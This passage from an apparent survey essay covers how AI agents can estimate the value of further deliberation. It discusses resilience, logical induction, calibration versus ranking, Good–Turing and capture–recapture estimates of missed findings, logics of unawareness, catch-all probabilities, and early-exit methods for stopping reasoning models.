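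An agent that has read 31 contracts has more weight behind its 70% than one that has read ten. Weight reflects how much evidence the agent already has, so it doesn't determine expected revision, which is how much the agent expects further work to change its answer. If an agent at 95% finds a troubling clause and falls to 50%, it has gained weight, but its expected Brier score has worsened from 0.0475 to 0.25, and the maximum possible expected revision has increased. Keynes also held that people can compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases, so an agent could seldom report weight as a number.

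The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure in the 1970s that is closer to expected revision. He called a probability *resilient* if it stays nearly the same no matter which of a given set of facts one learns, and he measured resilience as one minus the largest shift that learning one of those facts could cause. If the set contains only the result of the next step of analysis, the clause agent's 70% has a resilience of 0.5 and the urn agent's has a resilience of 1. If the set also includes what a look at the ball would show, the urn agent's resilience drops, so a claim of resilience means little unless the agent says which facts the probability is resilient to.

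Resilience doesn't depend on how likely the largest shift is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a 50-point fall gives the same resilience as the clause agent's one-in-three chance, but the expected improvement in the Brier score is about 0.00025 instead of 0.125. A client who fears the worst case may want to know the resilience, but one deciding whether to pay for more analysis needs the expected improvement.

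Both ideas describe what happens when new evidence arrives, but the clause agent's confidence will change only through further thinking. I. J. Good later called such probabilities *dynamic* and illustrated them with chess, where a player's estimate of who is winning changes during analysis while the board stays the same.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about claims that reasoning alone could settle. If one claim implies another, the theory requires the second to be at least as probable as the first. The person in Savage's example would therefore have to be as sure of the remote digit of π as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same reasoning, the clause agent should already be certain, one way or the other. The usual proof of the rule that expected future confidence equals present confidence also assumes a perfect reasoner who receives new evidence, so it doesn't automatically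 cover a limited reasoner who is still thinking.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a limited reasoner can satisfy a version of the rule. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the prices it lists. A slow process proves theorems one at a time. If the reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appeared.

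The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy could make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount. The researchers' algorithm achieves this by simulating the traders. Each day it combines a growing collection of strategies, works out how they would trade at different prices, and chooses prices at which the collection as a whole can gain almost nothing.

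A logical inductor learns to make its current probability for a claim equal the probability it expects to assign later. Roughly speaking, if a share paying $1 if the claim is true were priced at 50 cents, and the inductor expected a price of 70 cents next month, a trader could buy now and sell then. So current probabilities can match expected future ones when the updates come from more thinking, as well as when they come from new evidence.

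However, the match is guaranteed only eventually. The theorem concerns endless series of similar claims. The match becomes closer as a series goes on, but the theorem gives no point at which it is close enough. The reasoner's beliefs become fully consistent only in the limit of infinite time. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can work out in general how long it will take for the reasoner's probability for a provable claim to get within a given distance of 1. Earlier that year, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) had pointed out that algorithms whose probabilities become consistent in the limit offer only weak guarantees at any finite time.

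The guarantee of calibration has a similar gap. If the reasoner keeps giving claims a probability of about 80%, and the share of them that are true settles down, it settles at 80%. But the share may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series in which one claim depends on a digit of π, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give every claim 50%, but after a large group comes out true, nearly all of its 50% forecasts so far will have come true. A contract agent could have the same problem if all 40 contracts depended on one untested point of law. It might be right to give each contract a 50% chance of being safe, even though either all 40 would turn out to be safe or none would.

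Logical induction also has no way to direct computation towards the claim that matters for a decision, which is the main purpose of metareasoning. "Logical Induction" describes the method as impractical. The method also can't certify the clause agent's forecast for one pair of clauses on one afternoon.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Garrabrant and colleagues remark that calibration alone is a weak property, because a reasoner can cheat. If too few of its 80% claims are coming true, it can raise the average by also assigning 80% to claims it is sure of.

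Users often need an agent to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and a calibrated agent may be unable to. Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. One gives every answer 70% confidence, which is perfect calibration. The other gives 60% to each right answer and 50% to each wrong one. Its calibration is poor, because its 60% answers are always right and its 50% answers are always wrong. But a user with time to check 30 answers would catch all 30 mistakes by starting with the least confident ones. With the calibrated agent, the user would have to pick answers at random, catching nine mistakes on average. The poorly calibrated agent also has the better Brier score, 0.187 against 0.21, where lower is better.

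A standard measure of this ability is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The agent that always reports 70% confidence scores 50%, and the other agent scores 100%. Deliberation can improve ranking while leaving calibration unchanged. Before the extra step, the clause agent gives all 3,000 clause pairs 70% confidence, so its ranking score is 50%. After the step, its score is about 90%, and its calibration is still perfect.

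### What models learn when they learn to predict their accuracy

Training can greatly improve a language model's confidence estimates, but the improvement may come from different sources. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models with publicly available weights to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering and answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then tested them on topics left out of the training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

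The researchers measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with this accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the later one uses a number read directly from the model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence.

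Yax and colleagues then found that this trained confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training material. One model that had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication was tested on easy multiplication, where its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On less familiar questions, confidence was closer to *output consistency*, which measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. On the medical test, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine.

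The two signals usually agree, because a competent model that strongly favours one option is usually right. They disagree when it strongly favours a wrong one. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. Its consistency is about 0.88 on the researchers' scale in both cases, so confidence based on consistency is also the same. In the medical test, the model's confidence was far too high on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

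The researchers' explanation is that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, and a false belief from its training data may be as strong as a true one. Consistency is available as a signal for any question, and the models learned to use it early in training. They learned to follow accuracy later, much as an outside observer might learn which subjects a student is good at, and this carried over only to similar questions. The models weren't simply copying their final answer probabilities. When the researchers took the reading from halfway through the network, confidence still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy on arithmetic.

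A model with high consistency would probably give the same answer if asked again. This suggests that the answer is stable more than that it is true, and asking again isn't the same as thinking for longer. The study covered only factual questions answered directly, and a reasoning model that checks its work might catch errors that these models could not. Still, an agent can usefully say whether its confidence comes from a record on very similar cases or only from how strongly it prefers one answer. Consistency alone gives little protection if the agent is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of contract.

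### Does a calibrated agent owe a further report?

One might object that a well-calibrated agent does its duty by reporting its probability. A client who must act now should treat a 70% chance as a 70% chance, however the agent arrived at it. The agent has also considered thinking further and decided it wasn't worthwhile, so telling the client about that option seems to reopen a question the agent has already answered.

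The client, however, may be able to pay someone else to take the extra step. Suppose a company gains €40,000 if it signs and the clauses are compatible, loses €60,000 if it signs and they conflict, and gains nothing if it doesn't sign. At 70%, signing is worth €10,000 on average. If the clause agent takes the extra step first, the company signs at 95%, where signing is worth €35,000, and walks away at 20%. The average is then €23,333, so the step is worth €13,333. If a lawyer can do the same analysis for €2,000, the company should pay. If the company faced the same gains and losses on the urn, it should pay nothing for further thought. A company that hears only "70%" can't tell whether to pay for more analysis.

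This agrees with Good's 1967 theorem that, for an agent that updates its beliefs coherently, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision and raises it whenever the information might change the choice. The clause agent may still have been right to stop if it had a small budget or didn't know how much money was at stake.

The objection does hold in some cases. If the company must sign within the minute, it can't use the extra information. If a conflict would cost only €5,000, the company should sign whenever its confidence is above 11%. It would sign even at 20%, so the step is worth nothing to it, although the expected improvement in the Brier score is still 0.125. If the agent knew the company's stakes and could have bought the analysis at the same price, it already took those stakes into account when it decided to stop.

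A more practical worry is that the agent may forecast its revisions badly. The company can check by having the agent continue thinking in, say, one case in 20 and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones. If the agent keeps predicting small changes and then makes large ones, the company can adjust its forecasts in the other 19 cases. But the check covers only changes that more thinking would produce, so it can't reveal a danger that the agent has no concept of, such as the levy.

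## Estimating what was never examined or never conceived

The contract agent can count the files it never opened, but it has no list of the comparisons it failed to make or the dangers it has no concept of. Biologists who have trapped some of the species on an island face a similar problem, and they estimate how much they have missed from the pattern of their catches. If nearly every trap now holds a species they have already caught, few common species can be left. An agent can use its own ideas and findings to estimate what it has missed in the same way, as long as it keeps in mind what it is sampling from.

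### The chance that the next idea is new

Suppose an agent asks a language model 20 separate times for one way a plan could fail, and gets nine different answers. The four most common come up six, four, three, and two times, and the other five come up once each.

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the answers that haven't appeared yet, which is also the chance that the 21st answer will be new. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

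missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. Here it is 5/20, or 25%.

This works because an answer that appears only once among the 20 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19, and five of the 20 answers appear only once. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 but largely credited the idea to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple demonstration, but Good later forgot the details and nobody has recovered it.

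The 25% is the total probability of the unseen answers, not the fraction of possible failures that the agent has missed. The formula doesn't determine how many unseen answers share that probability. If there are five, with a 5% chance each, the agent has missed 5 of 14 answers (36%). If there are 250, with a 0.1% chance each, it has missed 250 of 259 (97%). These probabilities also reflect only how often the model mentions a failure, not how likely or harmful the failure is. A model may mention bad weather in every third answer and the bankruptcy of the only supplier in one answer out of 1,000.

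The statistician Anne Chao devised a rough minimum for the number of unseen answers. One version is f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), where f₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice. In the example this gives 5 × 4 / (2 × 2) = 5. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to estimate how many useful fragments of wording a search for better prompts has not yet found. There is no matching maximum, because any number of very rare answers could share a small amount of probability.

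Twenty draws are also very few. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the Good–Turing estimate is off by at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80 / n). For 20 draws this bound is 118 percentage points, which is too large to be informative. It falls to 16 points for 1,000 draws and 5 for 10,000. Typical errors are smaller than these bounds.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that f₁/n is the first term of a longer formula that also uses the number of answers seen twice, three times and so on. In the example, the extra terms only lower the estimate from 25% to about 24.5%. The full formula has almost no systematic error, but its results vary too much from sample to sample to be practical. Lee and Böhme therefore had a program search for compromises between f₁/n and the full formula, and these reduced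 the average squared error by about a fifth.

The draws must be separate. If the agent asks for 20 ideas in a single answer, the model will avoid repeating itself, so every idea will appear once and the formula will give 100%. The agent also needs a consistent rule for when two answers are the same. If it counts "the supplier goes bankrupt" and "the supplier stops delivering" as different answers, more answers will appear only once and the estimate will be higher.

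When these conditions are met, the agent can use the estimate to decide whether to keep thinking. If a new idea would improve the plan by €2 on average, a draw with a 25% chance of producing one is worth 50 cents, so the agent should make the draw if it costs 10 cents.

### Forecasting what a language model has yet to say

An agent may want to know how many new answers a long series of further draws would bring. For t times as many draws as it has already made, the classical forecast is

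new answers ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

For 20 more draws in the planning example (t = 1), the formula gives 3. For 60 more (t = 3), it gives −777, because the powers of t make the terms for a few frequent answers much larger than the rest. *Smoothed* versions of the formula prevent this by giving less weight to the later terms.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version to estimate how many mathematical theorems a language model can name. They asked nine models, released between 2023 and early 2025, for 20 theorems at a time and repeated the request 30,000 times per model. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical websites and counted names that led to the same page as one theorem. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189) because ChatGPT-4o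 had more theorems that it named only rarely. They also did this for human diseases. Depending on the model and the subject, the answers seen made up between 19% and 100% of the estimated total.

To test the method, Li and colleagues hid some of the theorem answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden answers contained. The predictions were close even when the hidden part was three times as large as the visible part. However, the published totals are forecasts for a hundred times as many answers, far outside the tested range.

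The estimated totals also depended on the prompt and the model's settings. Clearer instructions and a request for 20 theorems instead of 10 raised both the observed number and the estimated total, as did settings that let the model choose less likely words more often. Rewording the question doesn't teach the model any theorems, so each total describes what the model would eventually say under one prompt and one group of settings.

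The central limit of using such estimates with language models is that they measure what remains in the model's own distribution of outputs, not what remains in the world. Suppose the model would never mention the levy on stored customer records. After 10,000 draws, every answer might be a repeat, and the estimated missing mass would be zero. That estimate would be correct for the model's answers, but the company would still owe the levy. Spangher and colleagues note the same limit in their own estimates, which cover only what their sampling process has not yet drawn.

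A high missing mass is therefore a good reason to keep deliberating or warn the user, but a low one is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) illustrates the difference with ten identical scans of software for security flaws by an AI agent. The scans produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. On average, then, each scan had 5.5 findings that none of the others had, so an eleventh scan should add five or six. But all ten scans started from the same suspicious passages, which an earlier, fixed stage of the program had picked out, so no number of further scans would find a flaw elsewhere in the code.

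### Comparing what two reviewers found

*Capture–recapture* estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a later catch carry the mark.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects in a document and a second finds 10, six of which the first also found. Together they have found 16. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If the second reviewer also found half of all the defects in the document, there are 20 in total, so four remain unfound. The formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap: 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

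This assumes that the defects one reviewer finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. That can be false even if the reviewers never communicate. Say a document has 20 obvious defects and 20 subtle ones, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 20 defects, and 16.4 of those are found by both. The formula gives a total of 24.4, barely more than the 23.6 they have found between them. They would conclude that they had missed about one defect when they had missed about 16.

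In general, the estimate comes out at roughly

N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

where N is the true number of defects, p₁ and p₂ are each reviewer's average chance of finding one, and c is the covariance, a measure of how far the defects that are easy for one reviewer are also easy for the other. In the example, p₁ and p₂ are 0.5 and c is 0.16, so the estimate is 61% of the truth. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of defect, c is negative and the estimate is too high.

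Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how serious the problem can be when two records fail together. In each run, Theodoro shut down the relays for the system's two logs at the same moment, so both logs lost records from the same period. The true number of actions was between 316 and 353. Capture–recapture on the two logs gave estimates that were 54 too low on average. The 95% intervals looked very precise, typically about four actions wide, but they contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

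Theodoro then compared the logs with a different kind of evidence, the changes that the actions had left in the system. This time, the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs from the main result because of technical faults. A second record improves the estimate most when it fails for different reasons from the first.

### Language models that miss the same things

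Repeated samples from one language model share the same training, so they are like reviewers who all find the same defects easy to spot and the same ones hard.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had AI agents look for bugs in 20 software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times. Each run reported about 2,640 different findings, and on average 57% of them also appeared in any one other run. Capture–recapture on two such runs gives an estimated total of about 4,600. But the ten runs together produced 7,472 different findings, so the estimate was far too low even for what the same model went on to report. The last five runs alone added nearly 1,800 of those findings.

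More runs don't solve this if the statistical model is wrong. When Paina and colleagues assumed that every finding was equally likely to appear in a run, they estimated a total of 7,577 from the ten runs, which would leave only about 100 still to be found. That assumption fitted the data very badly. In the model that fitted best, most runs report a stable core of findings and rare new ones keep appearing forever, so there is no finite total. A software project has only a finite number of bugs, so if new findings really did keep appearing, nearly all of the later ones would have to be false alarms.

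The agents missed most of the bugs that maintainers fixed. One Luna run typically found 7.6% of them, and the best run by any model found 20.8%. A panel of AI judges, which the researchers checked against a human grader, considered about 85% of the agents' findings valid, so false alarms don't explain the mismatch. The agents were better at spotting local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support. Even within a single type of bug, Luna's runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' list.

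Using the maintainers as the second reviewer, instead of another Luna run, raises the capture–recapture estimate of the total from 4,600 to about 35,000. Neither figure is reliable. The first is too low because two runs of one model share blind spots, and the second is too high because agents and maintainers tend to notice different things.

Using a second model helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) studied AI systems that review work for errors. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, and sessions with different models shared 37% to 46%. If two reviewers find 100 errors each, an overlap of 52% implies a total of 146 errors, and an overlap of 41% implies 171. The paper presents the difference as descriptive, because models also differ in how many errors they find.

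Different models still share many of their mistakes. In the PROBE experiment, other models found only 5% of the maintainers' bugs that nine Luna runs had all missed, but 87% of the bugs that all nine had found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so better models may not be more independent reviewers.

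A user can plant defects instead of relying on a second reviewer, as Smyth and colleagues did in their file-review tasks. In reviews where the agent had opened every file, it found 67.6% of the planted defects. If it also found 10 real defects in such a review, a simple estimate of the real total would be 10 / 0.676, or about 15. This works only if the real defects are as easy to find as the planted ones, and users can't plant defects they have no concept of.

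### Why standard models of knowledge leave no room for unawareness

None of these methods can account for a danger that has no chance of appearing in the sample. Economists and logicians have asked the more basic question of how to describe an agent whose deliberation has such a gap.

The usual model of knowledge starts with a set of *states*, each a complete description of how the world might be. A claim is simply the set of states in which it is true, and the agent knows a claim if it is true in every state the agent considers possible. In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini published *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, which proves that models of this kind can't represent an agent that lacks a concept. They made three assumptions, which look like this for an agent that is unaware of the levy:

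- The agent doesn't know about the levy, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know.
- The agent is also unaware of its own unawareness of the levy.
- The agent can never know "I am unaware of the levy", because anyone who can think this already has the concept.

The agent can never know that it is unaware of the levy, so the claim "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the levy" is true in every state. The standard model treats claims that are true in exactly the same states as the same claim, so this is the same claim as "it is raining or it is not". An agent that knows such trivial truths must therefore know that it does not know of its own unawareness. But if the agent is unaware of the levy, it is also supposed to be unaware of that unawareness, and an agent that is unaware of something doesn't know that it doesn't know it. The contradiction means that the agent can't be unaware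 of the levy, or of anything else.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that the model fails even when it allows that a limited agent doesn't know every trivial truth. If the agent still knows every claim that follows from one it knows, then being unaware of a single thing means it knows nothing at all.

### Knowing that something escapes you

The proof depends on treating claims as just sets of states. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, avoid this by building on an earlier logic that gives each agent a separate list of the sentences it is aware of. An agent *explicitly* knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every state the agent considers possible and is on the agent's list. An agent can therefore be aware of only one of two sentences that are true in exactly the same states.

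Halpern and Rêgo then added a way to talk about "some sentence" without specifying which one. This lets them write

X(∃x ¬A x)

where X means "the agent explicitly knows", ∃x means "there is a sentence x", and ¬A x means "the agent is not aware of x". An agent can know this without knowing of any particular sentence that it is unaware of.

In Halpern and Rêgo's example, an investor and a broker both know that the NASDAQ share index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow. The broker also knows that Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings, a possibility the investor has never thought of. The investor's list contains the sentence about the index and the sentence "there is something the broker is aware of and I am not", so the investor knows that something is missing and can let the broker manage the money. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a family doctor who refers a patient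 to a cancer specialist because the specialist is aware of helpful things the doctor is not, even though the doctor can't say what they are.

The order of the symbols matters because the formula ∃x X(¬A x) would require a particular sentence that the agent knew it was unaware of, which would be absurd.

The contract agent could know that a local tax lawyer is aware of relevant things it is not, just as the investor could know this about the broker. Both need some reason to think so. An agent that adds "there may be things I have not thought of" to every answer is right, but the user can't tell which answers to worry about. The logic has no probabilities, so it can't express whether the gap is likely to matter.

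### Reserving probability for the unknown

One way to put a number on unlisted possibilities is to add an item to the list that stands for all of them. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this item the *catch-all hypothesis* in 1970.

Suppose the contract agent gives a 70% probability to "the contracts are safe", 20% to "there is a danger on my list" and 10% to "there is a danger not on my list". It then carries out a review that finds nothing. The review would always find nothing if the contracts were safe, and would find nothing 20% of the time if there were a listed danger. To update its beliefs, the agent also needs the chance that the review would find nothing if there were an unlisted danger, and it can't work this out because it doesn't know what the danger would be. If that chance is 20%, the probability of an unlisted danger falls from 10% to 3%, but if it is 100%, the probability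 rises to 12%.

The higher figure is more realistic, because a review aimed at known dangers would usually miss an unknown one. As the agent checks its list more carefully, unknown dangers make up more of the remaining risk. In this example, their share rises from a third to 71% after one clean review.

In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø studied what an agent should do when it discovers a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules some possibilities out, and the agent scales up the others in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism, the agent gives the new possibility some probability and scales the others down in proportion. Suppose it had given 91% to safety, 6% to a hidden penalty and 3% to a conflict between clauses. It then learns of the levy and gives it 10%. The others become 81.9%, 5.4% and 2.7%, so the penalty is still twice as likely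 as the conflict. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended the theory to agents that expect to discover something they can't yet describe and reserve probability for it in advance.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new concept can also be evidence about the old possibilities. The agent may have wondered whether the storage clause in file 12 was careless or a deliberate attempt to push some cost onto the company. Learning that the levy exists makes the deliberate attempt more likely, so it would be a mistake to scale down the probabilities of both explanations in proportion.

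A more serious objection is that nothing determines how much probability to reserve. An agent can put 1%, 10% or 40% in the catch-all without contradicting itself, and the proportional rule works equally well with any of these figures. The choice can determine whether the company should sign. Suppose signing gains €40,000 if all goes well, an unlisted danger would cost €1 million, and the agent has ruled out every danger on its list. The company should sign if the catch-all is 3%, since signing then gains €8,800 on average, but refuse if it is 4%, since signing then loses €1,600 on average.

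A track record is a better starting point than the Good–Turing estimate, which covers only what the model might still generate. If six of 200 earlier batches caused losses through a danger that no reviewer had listed, 3% is a reasonable first estimate of that risk. It will be too low if some losses have not yet been discovered, and it may not apply when the law has just changed, as it has with the levy.

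### The fault-tree experiments

People tend to be bad at judging how much is missing from a list. The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. A *fault tree* is a diagram that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The researchers showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each branch.

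Other people saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved those causes into "all other problems", increasing its share by the total that people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches.

| Tree | Average for "all other problems" | What it should have been |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full tree | 7.8% | |
| Without the starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
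| Without the battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People who saw the branches missing from the second tree assigned them 39 percentage points of probability, but removing those branches raised the catch-all by only six. Most of the difference went to the remaining branches. Even experienced car mechanics put too little probability in the catch-all. In another experiment, people gave a branch more probability when the researchers split it into two.

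The figures in the last column come from other people's estimates, not from records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein explained the inconsistency by saying that what is out of sight is out of mind.

In 1988 Edward Hirt and John Castellan questioned this explanation, arguing that people may remember the missing causes and file them under a remaining branch. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system could reasonably count a faulty starter as a battery or engine problem. People would then have good reason to give the remaining branches higher estimates, and their estimate for the catch-all would be less wrong than it looks.

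Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation in 2005. They suggested that people first divide the probability equally among the branches they see, then adjust too little for what they know. Equal shares would put 14% in each branch of the full tree and 25% in each of the four branches of a shortened one. This would explain why the catch-all grew when branches were removed, but by much less than it should have. On this account, the length of the list affects the answer even if people forget nothing.

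A user can run the same test on an agent that reports a catch-all probability. The user can ask for that probability once with the full list of dangers and once, in a fresh session, with several removed. It should rise by about the total probability the agent gave the removed dangers. If it hardly changes, the agent's figure depends mostly on how the list was drawn up.

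## Whether language models can tell that they have reasoned enough

An agent that can't list everything it has missed may still be able to tell that it should keep thinking. Reasoning models make this easy to test on a single problem, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher can interrupt the reasoning at any point, make the model answer at once, and compare that answer with the one it gives when allowed to finish. Most of this research aims to reduce computation, and nearly all of it uses *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions with known answers.

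### Overthinking and underthinking

A model *overthinks* when it keeps reasoning after its answer has stopped improving. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the number of the step where the right answer first appears by the total number of steps, so an answer that appears at step 10 of 40 gives a ratio of 0.25. The paper tested three models on 500 maths problems, and all three wrote a significant number of ineffective steps in more than half of the samples. In one example, the model had the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

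*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models frequently reach a right answer, then keep reasoning and end up with a wrong one. This happened more often when they had to write a free-form answer than when they chose from a list.

A model *underthinks* when it answers before its reasoning can support a good answer. An observer with the answer key can identify underthinking and overthinking afterwards, but the model has to recognise them without the key, and the two can look the same while it is reasoning. When a model writes "Wait, let me check", it may be about to correct a mistake or to repeat a calculation that was already right.

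For the same reason, the ratio can overstate how much reasoning a model should have skipped. The right answer may first appear as a guess, and the model may need the remaining steps to check it.

### Signals that a program can read

*Early-exit* methods try to stop a model's reasoning at the right moment. A program monitors some signal while the model reasons, and when the signal passes a threshold, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.

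One such signal is agreement between intermediate answers. The program prompts the model for its current answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning when several in a row match. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 versions of this rule on two models and three sets of maths problems. None met any of the three standards for accuracy and savings that the researchers had set in advance. In one case, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the right one, 46, so a rule that required three matching answers would have stopped it at 37.

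A model that has to answer before it finishes reasoning will give a placeholder, and may repeat it until its reasoning reaches an answer. Mo and colleagues asked for the answer in two different wordings at the same point in the reasoning. The two replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third.

Requiring more agreement helps, but it saves fewer tokens. A rule that stopped the model after 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, and in 216 cases it stopped the model on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. If it had continued, the model would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 16, and exchanged one wrong answer for another in 45.

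A program can also measure the model's confidence in a trial answer from the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. A method called DEER does this at natural breaks in the reasoning. DEER met all three standards in the tests by Mo and colleagues. At a saving of 28%, it lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, while the best agreement rule lowered it by six points.

Stopping when the model is confident still sometimes prevents it from correcting a wrong answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked at cases where confidence or agreement would have stopped the model at a wrong answer. If it had kept reasoning, the model would have corrected itself in 42.4% of these cases for confidence and 54.8% for agreement.

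DEER also did much worse outside mathematics. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) applied it to Nemotron-Nano-8B, and the model's accuracy on one set of programming problems fell from 44.2% to 17.4%. One likely reason is that a trial answer in programming is a whole program, while in mathematics it may be a single number.

The model's internal activity offers a third signal. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, trained a small separate network, called a *probe*, to read this activity and estimate four probabilities:

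- The model would be right if it answered now.
- It would be right if it finished reasoning normally.
- It would have a right answer at some later point, even if it then lost it.
- Its current answer is the one it would finish with.

A simple rule then weighs these forecasts against a penalty for each token. If a right answer scores 1 and each token deducts 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile. On five sets of maths problems from outside the training data, the method cut token use by 41% with one model and 51% with another, without losing accuracy.

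When the penalty for using tokens was high, the rule gave most weight to whether finishing the reasoning would change the answer or make it right, and little weight to whether the current answer was right. This fits the theory of metareasoning, in which an agent stops when more thinking would bring too little benefit, even if it is still unsure. However, the experiment shows only that a trained probe can extract this information, and doesn't show whether the model can report it.

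### Asking the model directly

Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, had the model make the *sufficiency judgment* itself. They began with reasoning written by a model called Qwen3-32B. After each sentence they forced an answer, which let them find the earliest point at which the model could answer correctly. It often came just before the model began to question or check itself. Their method, Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning (DTSR), uses this pattern to decide when to ask:

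1. The model reasons normally until it writes a cue such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But let me".
2. If at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, the program copies the question and the reasoning so far into a separate prompt. It asks how confident the model is, from 0 to 100, that this reasoning is sufficient. A score of 100 means that the reasoning leads directly to the final answer with nothing more to work out.
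3. If the score is below the threshold, the model returns to the cue and continues.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, which Xiang and colleagues set at 100, the program ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer.

In one maths example, the model scored its reasoning 75 at the first check and reached 100 at the fourth. The prompt leaves it no room to reason about each score before giving it.

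The table shows the average results on five sets of maths and science questions.

| Model | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with DTSR | Tokens with full reasoning | Tokens with DTSR | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 81.0% | 6,510 | 4,428 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 84.8% | 5,761 | 3,748 | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 5,638 | 4,010 | 28.9% |

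The method shortened the smallest model's reasoning by 48% on school-level maths problems but only 10% on very hard science questions. On programming problems, the method cut the length by more than half with little loss of accuracy. The checks take time, but the total time per question still fell by 25% and 39% on the two sets of questions where the researchers measured it.

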